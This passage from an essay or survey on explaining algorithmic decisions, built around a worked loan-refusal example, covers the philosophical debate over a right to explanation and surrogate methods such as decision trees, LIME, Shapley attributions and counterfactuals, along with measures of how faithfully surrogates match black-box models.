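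Górski bases his "justifiable AI" approach to credit scoring on this difference. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). Nobody expects a judge to disclose which neurons fired while she decided a case, and he thinks technical explanations of AI often offer something similar. But a judge who relies on an expert witness must do more than report that the expert has decided the matter. Górski likewise wants a bank that relies on a credit score to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them with an argument. On this account, the bank can leave the model's exact workings undisclosed and concentrate on how the score fits into its procedure.

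He is right that a list of weights justifies nothing. The comparison with judges works less well, because it makes the cause of a decision seem almost irrelevant. A higher court can test a judge's written reasons against the law and the evidence, and if they are sound, it may not matter what else she was thinking. Suppose the lender writes Ana an accurate, well-argued letter about her modest income. The letter might justify refusing someone, but the lender approves people with the same income every day and would have approved Ana if she had not moved. The letter therefore justifies a rule that the lender does not follow. The overseer needs a true explanation to identify the actual rule before it can ask the lender to justify it.

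The justification may also need to cover more than one case. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, considers a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, of using an AI tool to review foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and the students received no evidence or grounds. If the department had disclosed the phrases that the tool treated as suspicious, students would have known which posts to delete, but the public would still have had no argument for revoking visas over social media posts. Pamuk calls for system-level justifications, which defend how a whole system distributes benefits and burdens. They would use standards set by a political process and be stated in language the public can understand.

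She is also wary of counterfactuals, which state what the decision would have been if a named input had been different. They help people get what they want, but they also give the institution power over how those people behave. She imagines a child protection agency telling parents which changes would get their child back, perhaps moving home or having mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, without knowing whether the advice made sense. Ana's case is milder, but if the lender tells her only to stay put for a year, she can follow that advice to get the loan without learning whether the rule behind it is any good, and the advice may not help her challenge the refusal.

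### Whether there is a right to an explanation

Some philosophers argue that people have a moral right to explanations of this kind. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from cases such as that of Washington, D.C., which introduced a model in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh holds that something is a right if it protects a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes a tolerable burden.

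The interest in this case is what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to put one's interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and contest mistakes. People need this ability most in hierarchical institutions that they cannot reasonably avoid. If decision-makers could choose whether to explain, people would depend on the goodwill of those they need protection from, so Vredenburgh wants people to be able to demand explanations. These would cover the causes of a decision and the reasons for it, in terms of the institution's rules. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, defend a similar right but base it on trust and informed consent.

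Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases no such right exists. They examine the most plausible versions, including a right to an explanation of a specific decision and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to secure or not the best way to obtain the good it is meant to provide. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

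The disagreement depends a good deal on how rare those cases are. Ana's looks like one of them, and it is not isolated, because the lender applies the same rule to 60 of its 1,000 applicants. A learned model repeats its mistakes wherever they apply, so unjustified decisions may come in large batches. But a regulator could discover the rule by testing applications with and without a move, and if regulators did this routinely, Ana would have less need of her own explanation. The case for giving some overseer the power to get an explanation therefore seems stronger than the case for giving it to every applicant. Vredenburgh's proposal goes some way in this direction, since it includes free expert explanations of how a system treats the population as a whole.

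Cordasco and Véliz also take a middle position. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to explanation, because such a right would reduce accuracy, but that legality, fairness or trust can still require a full explanation in particular cases. A loan refusal that may rest on an unlawful factor could be one such case.

Robbins accepts that explanations from AI can be useful, but he opposes a principle that requires them. He argues that required explanations can guard against bad decisions only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, and that people who know this can write the rule themselves, without machine learning. That last step doesn't seem to follow, because a regulator can recognise that race and star signs are bad reasons to refuse a loan without being able to write a complete lending rule with the right weight for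 every feature. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) is less drastic. It recommends against using AI to replace most of a decision and leaving people to check the outputs, but allows opaque systems in supporting roles, even when the stakes are high, provided that someone can still explain the decision.

### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that defenders of the right single out automated decisions without good reason. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made a related charge in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are and then hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, not the workings of their brains, and Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms explained at a comparable level.

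The charge succeeds against anyone who insists on seeing every weight in a network. It is weaker against the four tests, since an overseer would also want a loan officer's answer to be true, relevant and usable. Robbins similarly says that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, whoever or whatever makes it.

Openness to checking is different, because requiring it does hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer's stated reason is hard to verify. Doshi-Velez and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons, and nobody can make an officer forget Ana's application and decide it again without the move. An overseer can run that experiment on a model, usually with little effort. The higher standard is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to expect better records from a bank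 than from a friend who lends money.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI to a similar standard to people for now, though they allow that the standards may later diverge. They see no need, for example, to excuse AI systems from explaining their decisions, as juries are excused. Juries have this protection partly because public pressure might push them towards popular but wrong verdicts, and a model is not subject to that pressure. A person can usually recall something about a decision when a complaint arrives, but an AI system keeps no record unless its designers arranged for one. The lender therefore has to decide, before it refuses anyone, whether to store what an overseer would need to reconstruct the decision.

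## Surrogate explanations and how they are built

A lender that has kept its model can rerun Ana's application at any time, with or without changes. Each run returns only one word, but many runs can reveal a pattern that a surrogate can describe. A global surrogate covers all the cases the model decides, while a local surrogate covers only cases near one decision.

### The common recipe

Most surrogates come from the same four steps, which Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, set out as a short algorithm for the local kind:

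1. Choose a set of cases, either real applications or invented variations on them.
2. Query the black box and record its output for each case.
3. Fit a simple model to those outputs, counting some cases more heavily than others if necessary.
4. Read the explanation off the simple model, for example as a rule or a list of weights.

Fitting a surrogate resembles ordinary training, except that the surrogate learns to predict the original model's outputs, right or wrong, instead of whether past borrowers repaid. It can therefore copy a bad model very accurately. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying decision trees, gives a simple procedure. The user trains a neural network, replaces the recorded outcomes in the data with the network's outputs, and fits a decision tree at most three levels deep. For a local surrogate, the user does the same with cases generated around one instance.

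None of these steps requires white-box access, but choosing sensible cases usually requires some data on real applicants. The lender has this data and an outsider may not, so the actor is often better placed than the overseer to build the surrogate.

### A decision tree for every case

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, an algorithm that copies a neural network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions about a case, each leading to another question or to an output. TREPAN starts by relabelling the training data with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree from the top, always extending the node (a point in the tree) with the highest value of

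reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. TREPAN would extend a node with 40% reach and 80% fidelity, which scores 0.08, before a node with 10% reach and 50% fidelity, which scores 0.05.

Ordinary tree-building runs short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because each question divides the data further. TREPAN can generate more by drawing a random value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, keeping the values consistent with the answers to earlier questions, and querying the network. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. But because it draws each feature separately, it may generate unlikely applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job.

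A TREPAN question can list several conditions and require only some of them, such as at least two of a high income, no missed payments and a long-held job. The algorithm stops extending a node when nearly all the cases there get the same output, and it stops growing the tree at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions. On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. For recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions. Trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data averaged 155 and were slightly less accurate.

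For Ana's lender, a tree with two questions copies the model perfectly. The first question is whether the applicant earns at least 30,000 and, if so, the second is whether she has recently moved. Ana can follow her own path through the tree, and a regulator can see the rule for all 1,000 applicants. For a model with 2,500 variables, a tree with 15 questions would probably have to leave things out.

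### A linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up covering every case in order to describe one case more closely. Their method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain the output for a case x, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

- f is the black box, and f(z) is its output for a case z.
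- g is a candidate surrogate from a class of readable models, such as linear models with few terms.
- πₓ (pi) gives each case z a weight, πₓ(z), which falls as z becomes less like x.
- L measures how badly g reproduces f, with errors near x counting most.
- Ω (omega) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model.

For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues define the error and the weights as

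L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the sampled cases, and z′ is a simplified description of z in ones and zeros. D is the distance between two cases. The kernel width σ (sigma) sets how quickly a case's weight falls with its distance from x, so a small σ confines the explanation to cases very like x. Ω is zero for up to K features and infinite beyond that, which makes K a strict limit on the length of the explanation. In practice, LIME generates variations on x, queries the black box about each, picks K features and fits their weights.

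In Ana's case, let "income" be 1 for someone who earns 34,000 and 0 for someone with a low income, and let "moved" be 1 for someone who has recently moved and 0 for someone who has not. Counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and weighting the four combinations equally, the best linear fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.5 × income − 0.5 × moved

| Income | Moved | Black box | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
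| 34,000 | Yes (Ana) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 34,000 | No | 1 | 0.75 |
| Low | No | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low | Yes | 0 | −0.25 |

The surrogate is off by 0.25 every time and reproduces 67% of the variation in the black box's outputs (R² = 0.67). The weight of +0.5 for income averages two effects. A higher income turns refusal into approval for people who have not moved (an effect of 1) and changes nothing for people who have (an effect of 0). The lender's rule requires two conditions at once, which a formula that adds up separate effects cannot express. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

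### Shapley attributions

An attribution is a number stating how much one feature contributed to one output. LIME's weights are attributions of a kind, but they depend on settings that its designers chose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which takes its attributions from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. SHAP treats the features as players and the output as the payoff:

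φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ (phi) is the attribution to feature i, and n is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the black box's average output when only the features in S are known, and S ∪ {i} is the same set with i added.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1.

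As Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i if the features become known in random order. The attribution is therefore the average, over all possible orders, of the change in the expected output when feature i becomes known.

Ana's income and her move can be revealed in only two orders. Before either is known, the expected output is 0.54, the approval rate for all 1,000 applicants. If only her income is known, it is 0.9, because the lender approves 540 of the 600 people who earn enough. If her move is known, it is 0, whatever she earns.

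| Order | Change due to income | Change due to moving |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then move | 0.54 to 0.9, or +0.36 | 0.9 to 0, or −0.9 |
| Move, then income | 0 to 0, or 0 | 0.54 to 0, or −0.54 |
| Average | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The attributions sum to −0.54, the difference between Ana's output and the average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature gets no attribution, and that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall. They proved that for a given v, only Shapley's formula satisfies all three conditions.

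Lundberg and Lee showed that a surrogate can also produce SHAP's numbers if it is a linear regression of LIME's type, fitted with particular weights. These weights force the surrogate to match the average output and the output for x exactly. For Ana, that means 0.54 when neither feature is known and 0 when both are. The surrogate errs when only one feature is known, giving 0.72 instead of 0.9 for her income alone and −0.18 instead of 0 for her move alone.

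Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the regression version, therefore uses a sample of the sets and needs only query access to the model. For models made of many decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact values efficiently by using the structure of the trees, which requires access to the model itself.

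### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a counterfactual explanation. A loan applicant learns that she was refused because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She now knows what income to aim for or, if she already earns £45,000, that the lender's data is wrong.

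Like a surrogate, a counterfactual explains an output by how the black box responds to other inputs, without describing the internals, and it depends on somebody's choice of which inputs to try. This section therefore includes counterfactuals, although they involve no fitted model and so are not strictly surrogates. Builders can also derive counterfactuals from a surrogate, in which case the surrogate's mistakes may carry over. *ReasonX* derives contrasting rules from its surrogate tree and then measures how well they hold for the black box.

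Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by searching for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, y′ is the output she wanted, and d is the distance between the actual and altered data. λ (lambda) sets how much the output matters compared with the distance, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies among people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

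This version of the search uses the mathematics of training neural networks and requires access to the model's internals. The lender has that access, but an overseer who can only query the model has to try changes and check the decision each time. Ana's case takes three attempts. Lowering her income gets a refusal, lowering it and undoing her move gets another refusal, and undoing the move alone gets an approval, so the explanation is "had you not moved, you would have been approved".

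### The same refusal, explained differently

| Method | Question | Income | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | What rule reproduces the lender's decisions? | High enough to reach the next question | Leads to refusal |
| Linear model | How much does each feature change the output, averaged over the four combinations? | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shapley values | How do Ana's features account for the gap between the average output and hers? | +0.18 | −0.72 |
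| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have got her the loan? | Not mentioned | The whole answer |

All of these are correct calculations about the same black box. The linear model gives income and the move equal weight because it is fitted with equal emphasis on people who have moved and people who have not. Shapley values give the move four times as much weight as income because most people with Ana's income get loans, so the move makes her case unusual. The counterfactual leaves income out because no change to it would have changed the decision.

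People can mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. Ana might reasonably read "income +0.18" as a sign that earning more would improve her chances, but the model would refuse her at any income. A regulator might wrongly conclude from the counterfactual that the lender ignores income. Wachter and colleagues warn of a similar mistake with race. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on it, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

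Larger models produce the same kind of disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment that applied six attribution methods to the same outputs on four tasks. The median rank correlation between the explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021), Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues picked a random person from a census data set and got conflicting explanations from LIME and SHAP at their default settings. They blame researchers for offering solutions before defining the problem, and doubt that one method suits both a refused customer and a regulator looking for discrimination.

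### The builder's choices

Even with a single method, the builder can change the answer by choosing different cases. The table shows the linear surrogate for Ana's refusal fitted to three different sets:

| Cases | Income | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 real applicants | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| The four combinations, weighted equally | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| The four combinations, weighted towards Ana | +0.2 | −0.8 |

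In the last row, a case that differs from Ana's in one feature counts a quarter as much as her own, and a case that differs in both counts a sixteenth as much. Income matters more than moving in the first row and much less in the last, although the black box has not changed. If the builder kept narrowing the neighbourhood, the weights would approach 0 and −1, which agrees with the counterfactual.

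For a continuous feature, even the direction of its apparent effect can change with the size of the region the surrogate covers. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a wavy curve at the same point, and the lines sloped up or down depending on the range they covered. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi and colleagues sampled within circles of different sizes around one case. One feature's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Annexe 3* that small changes in the scale of LIME's neighbourhood can produce very different explanations.

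Builders use very different neighbourhoods. LIME's default kernel width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or about 2.7 for 13 features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, say such a width "cannot be regarded as truly local". *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports using a width of 0.1. An overseer who learns only that the lender "used LIME" therefore doesn't know how wide a range of applicants the explanation covers.

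For Shapley values, the equivalent choice is the reference population, the people the method compares the applicant with. The lender could compare Ana with only the 540 applicants it approved, instead of all 1,000, and fill in unknown features from their data. The attributions would then be 0 for income and −1 for moving, since all of those people earn enough and none has moved. If the lender compared her with the 400 people on low incomes, the attributions would be +0.45 and −0.45. Sarpong and Commey get a similar result from a model that multiplies two features, and stress that neither answer is an error. In van Fraassen's terms, the reference population supplies the alternatives in a why-question. If Ana is asking why her neighbour got a loan and she did not, the approved applicants are the better comparison.

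The builder also has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. Lundberg and Lee define v by averaging over people who share the known features, but in practice they usually simplify by treating features as independent. The simplification makes no difference for Ana, because equal shares of every income group have moved. But suppose the lender's files also record a change of address, which always coincides with a move and is never used by the model. The simplified method gives the change of address an attribution of 0, while the original definition gives it −0.33, the same as the move itself, because learning either fact reveals the other. The second result would mislead a regulator looking for the inputs the model uses, although someone studying what the records reveal about applicants might prefer it.

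The limit on a surrogate's complexity matters most when it is tight. Suppose the lender's surrogate tree may contain only one question about one feature. The best choice is income, and the resulting tree agrees with the model for 940 of the 1,000 applicants. The other 60 are all the people in Ana's position, whom the tree would wrongly approve. The tree gives the right decision for the 40 people on low incomes who have also moved, but only half of the reason. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a successor to TREPAN that makes this trade-off explicit by having the builder set both a size limit and a maximum number of misclassified examples.

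Counterfactuals depend on the distance function and on which features the search may change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, a simple distance function produced a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. The function gave a point of grade average the same weight as a point on the exam, although exam scores vary far more. After they adjusted for this, the counterfactual kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

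Their first attempt also assigned students fractional and negative values for race, so they had to restrict race to the two values in the data. Restrictions on what may change can be just as important for a loan. If the lender lets the search alter only what an applicant can still change, the search can't alter Ana's past move and finds nothing. The explanation would then no longer tell her what had counted against her.

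### Newer surrogates

Much recent work keeps LIME's method but replaces the linear model with a more flexible one. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) first fit an ordinary decision tree to the black box's outputs near the case. They then convert the tree into a small neural network with the same structure, but with gradual thresholds instead of sharp ones, and train it to match the black box more closely. On a data set of Californian house prices, the average R² was 0.297 for a linear surrogate, 0.890 for an ordinary tree and 0.960 for the neural tree.

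The linear model sometimes did better than the flexible surrogate. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, it scored 0.865 and the neural tree 0.713. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs with different random samples. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between runs was 0.816 for the neural tree and 0.980 for the linear model, where 1 means that the features had the same relative weights every time. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation may help in finding a more faithful explanation. It may help a researcher who can run the method repeatedly, but an applicant gets only one letter, and the reasons in it should not depend on the random sample.

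Shrestha and colleagues use a surrogate made of straight segments whose slope can change at certain points. They draw samples directly from a ball around the case, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant cases little weight. Across five data sets, including one about credit, their method's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. Much of this improvement came from better sampling, since an earlier method with the same sampling but a linear surrogate had cut LIME's error by 47%. *ABLE* (2025) also concentrates on choosing better cases. It builds its local models from adversarial pairs, which draw on research into small changes that flip a model's output.

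Other methods change the form of the explanation. *SymTorch* (2026) fits a mathematical formula near the case being explained, and its formulas matched the black box much more closely than LIME did on eight data sets. Even a short formula can mean little to a loan applicant, so this method probably suits engineers better. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) uses a language model to query the black box and then produce the surrogate.

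The number of global surrogate methods has also grown. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 ways of simplifying random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, using 67 real data sets and 11 simulated settings. No method was best for every purpose. When the forest predicted a number, a tree with a linear model in each branch matched its outputs best overall, while other methods better preserved its structure. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that a surrogate can match a forest's outputs closely while relying on different variables, and so give a misleading account of how the forest decides.

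## Fidelity of a surrogate to the black box

An overseer who receives an explanation from a surrogate needs to know the surrogate's fidelity, or how closely it matches the model that made the decision. Builders often report fidelity as one number, which can be high even when the surrogate is wrong about the decision in dispute. There is also no agreed minimum score. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose measures of explanation quality. More of the measures concern fidelity than any other property, but few measures of any kind come with a threshold for a good score.

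### Four measures

The one-question tree described earlier, which uses only income, matches the lender's model except that it wrongly approves the 60 higher earners who have recently moved. How good this income surrogate looks depends on the measure.

The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the black box give the same output. Here it is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that approved everyone would agree with the black box in 54% of cases.

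R² is more common for numerical outputs, such as probabilities. It compares the surrogate's errors with the variation in the black box's outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − m)²

Here f(x) is the black box's output for a case, g(x) is the surrogate's, and m is the black box's average output. R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one that always predicts m, and negative for one that does worse than that. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the income surrogate's squared errors add up to 60 and the black box's squared deviations from m add up to 248.4, so R² is 0.76.

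Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's near one case. Shrestha and colleagues compare the two models' outputs at 50,000 invented points within a set distance of the case. The result depends on what counts as near. The income surrogate matches the black box on three of the four combinations of income and moving, or 75%. With the weights used earlier to concentrate on Ana, the figure falls to 36%, because the combination it gets wrong is hers.

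Counterfactual faithfulness depends on how the surrogate and the black box respond when an input changes. The table shows whether the surrogate correctly predicts the effect of changing an applicant's income from one side of 30,000 to the other, and of switching the answer to whether the applicant has moved.

| Applicants | Number | Same output? | Right about changing income? | Right about changing the move? |
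|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30,000, not moved | 540 | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 30,000, moved | 60 | No | No | No |
| Under 30,000, not moved | 360 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Under 30,000, moved | 40 | Yes | No | Yes |

The surrogate is right about 1,300 of these 2,000 changes (65%), and about both changes for only 360 applicants. It correctly approves the 540 people in the top row but wrongly implies that they could move house without losing the loan.

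### A separate explanation system

Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed a way for regulators to measure fidelity. They separate the system that explains decisions from the system that makes them. For each case, the explanation system produces a human-readable rule that makes its own prediction from the same inputs. The decision system's designer wants its predictions to match real outcomes, while the explanation system's designer wants the rule's predictions to match the decision system's. That match should hold both for the case itself and after small changes to it, such as a change in the applicant's race.

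Anyone who can query the decision system can make this comparison, so the company does not have to reveal the system's internals. The comparison shows how often the explanations are faithful and in which cases they are not. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that separate firms could specialise in explanation.

They also suggest that a regulator could require explanations for only a certain proportion of cases, or only in certain contexts. The decision system could then use much more complex logic for the few cases that need it. A requirement set as a proportion is risky, though. If the regulator demanded 90% and counted only matching outputs, the income surrogate would pass, and the lender would never have to explain why it refuses people who have recently moved. A requirement tied to context seems safer. For example, the income surrogate would fail if the regulator required a faithful explanation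 for every refusal.

### Averages and disputed cases

The income surrogate's 94% fidelity comes from agreeing with the lender's model on all 540 approvals and on 400 of the 460 refusals, or 87%. It disagrees on all 60 people whom the model refuses only because they have moved. Applicants rarely complain about getting a loan, so more than half of the cases behind the score have little to do with any likely dispute. Poyiadzi and colleagues report fidelity separately for the two possible outputs, which here would show the 87% but not the surrogate's complete disagreement with the model on those 60 people.

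A surrogate that can test only one condition achieves the highest fidelity by copying the black box's most common pattern and ignoring the rare one. People rejected for an unusual reason are therefore especially likely to get a wrong explanation, and they may also have the best grounds for complaint.

A surrogate with a much lower score can explain Ana's case perfectly. Take the rule "refuse everyone who has moved and approve everyone else". It agrees with the model on all 100 people who have moved, including Ana, but wrongly approves the 360 people on low incomes who have not. Its overall agreement is 64%. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two kinds of success:

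overall error = share of cases covered × error there + share not covered × error elsewhere

An explanation covers the cases that match the explained case on the features it uses. The moving rule's overall error is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. All of this error comes from people whose decisions the rule was not meant to explain, so choosing the surrogate with the best overall score would mean discarding the right explanation for Ana.

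Real data show similar differences in fidelity between groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on two types of black box, using data on income, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants, and compared groups defined by sex or race. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. Rebalancing the groups when fitting the surrogates reduced the gaps in some settings but did not eliminate them.

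Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that such errors can distort a judgment about discrimination. The error in a surrogate's estimate of the gap in approval rates between two groups equals the difference between its average errors for those groups. Ana's lender approves 60% of people who have not moved and none of those who have. The income surrogate, which has 94% fidelity, approves 60% of both groups, so an overseer who relied on it would conclude that the lender treats them equally.

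An actor should therefore report fidelity for the cases in dispute. It should at least check that the surrogate reproduces the decision it is meant to explain. A surrogate that would have approved Ana cannot explain why the lender refused her. The actor should then report fidelity for other refusals, for similar applicants and for small changes to the disputed application. Fidelity scores by sex and race would help, but they would not show that the surrogate is wrong about people who moved recently, because nobody knew in advance to check that group. A list of the surrogate's errors could show this, since all 60 people on it would have moved recently.

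### Matching outputs and matching reasons

A surrogate can agree with the model on every real applicant and still give a false explanation. Suppose again that the lender's files record a change of address that always coincides with a move, and that the model never uses the change of address. A surrogate that uses income and the change of address would match all 1,000 decisions but use the wrong feature. Only an invented applicant who had moved without changing address, or the reverse, would expose the error.

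Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this difference for eleven language models. They wanted to know whether studying a model with open internals could explain a closed one, so their surrogates were other language models rather than simple models fitted to a black box. The models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about passages of text. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the log-odds between yes and no. They then deleted one sentence at a time, took the resulting change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution, and compared these attributions between the two models.

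They scored the match as a squared correlation, where 1 means one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly after rescaling. The median was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions fell to 0.17. So two models could largely agree on the answers while relying on rather different parts of the text.

Part of the gap came from pooling the questions. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. Among the other questions, they were 0.41 and 0.43. Much of the original 0.72 arose because both models usually told the two kinds of question apart. When both models answered correctly, they matched better on attributions than on predictions. Models therefore don't always share answers more than reasons, but a high overall match on answers is weak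 evidence of a match on reasons.

Explanation quality also varied by question. Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to predict which sentence had most influenced the closed model GPT-4o. Qwen succeeded 82% of the time in the third of questions where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, and 47% of the time in the rest. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident did not raise its success rate. An overseer should not assume that a surrogate's confidence shows how well it explains another model.

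A surrogate can also match a model closely but miss what made the model accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. But against actual costs, the network scored 0.87, an ordinary linear model trained on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored only 0.67. The surrogate did not capture the behaviour that made the network more accurate than the ordinary model.

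A surrogate's imperfect fidelity matters less for explaining a decision than for justifying it, because an explanation only has to match what the model did. If a lender defends a complex model by saying it predicts defaults better than a simple one, the lender cannot use the surrogate to show what the extra complexity contributes, since the surrogate may have left that part out.

Fidelity can also change when the population changes. In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network and a surrogate on Californian housing data, using only the middle 80% by income. R² was about 0.65 in that range and in the top tenth, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth. A lender that starts serving poorer applicants would need to measure fidelity again, even if its model and surrogate stayed the same.

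### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

The builder can often improve fidelity by making the surrogate more complex or by applying it to fewer cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the range of cases a surrogate describes its coverage. Ana's lender illustrates the trade-off:

| Surrogate | Cases covered | Questions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant earn at least 30,000? | All 1,000 | 1 | 94% |
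| Does the applicant earn at least 30,000 and, if so, has she moved? | All 1,000 | 2 | 100% |
| Has the applicant moved? | The 600 who earn at least 30,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Always refuse | Ana only | 0 | 100% |

A surrogate can be perfectly simple and perfectly faithful and still explain nothing. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that an accurate surrogate for a very small region is probably not much use, and when two surrogates are equally simple and faithful, they prefer the one that covers a wider region. They also recommend examining a range of region sizes rather than assuming one is right. In one experiment, they fitted 500 surrogates to different random samples at each size. As the region grew, average fidelity fell and the surrogates differed slightly more from one another.

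The surrogate for the 600 higher earners would probably serve Ana best, provided the lender says which applicants it covers. The lender could tell her, "Among people who earn at least 30,000, we refuse those who have recently moved," which is short and true. Without the income condition, someone who earns 20,000 could conclude that not moving would get her a loan.

An overseer therefore has reason to choose which cases the surrogate must cover based on the dispute, and to insist on high fidelity for those cases, even if the explanation gets longer. With 2,500 variables, it may get too long for an applicant to use. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks surrogates should be avoided altogether in high-stakes decisions because they are imperfect and make errors.

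### When methods disagree

Fidelity scores do not settle which explanation to believe when methods disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

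Because methods calculate raw attributions on different scales, most of the data scientists instead compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. One, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. If each explanation lists five features and they share three, feature agreement is 0.6.

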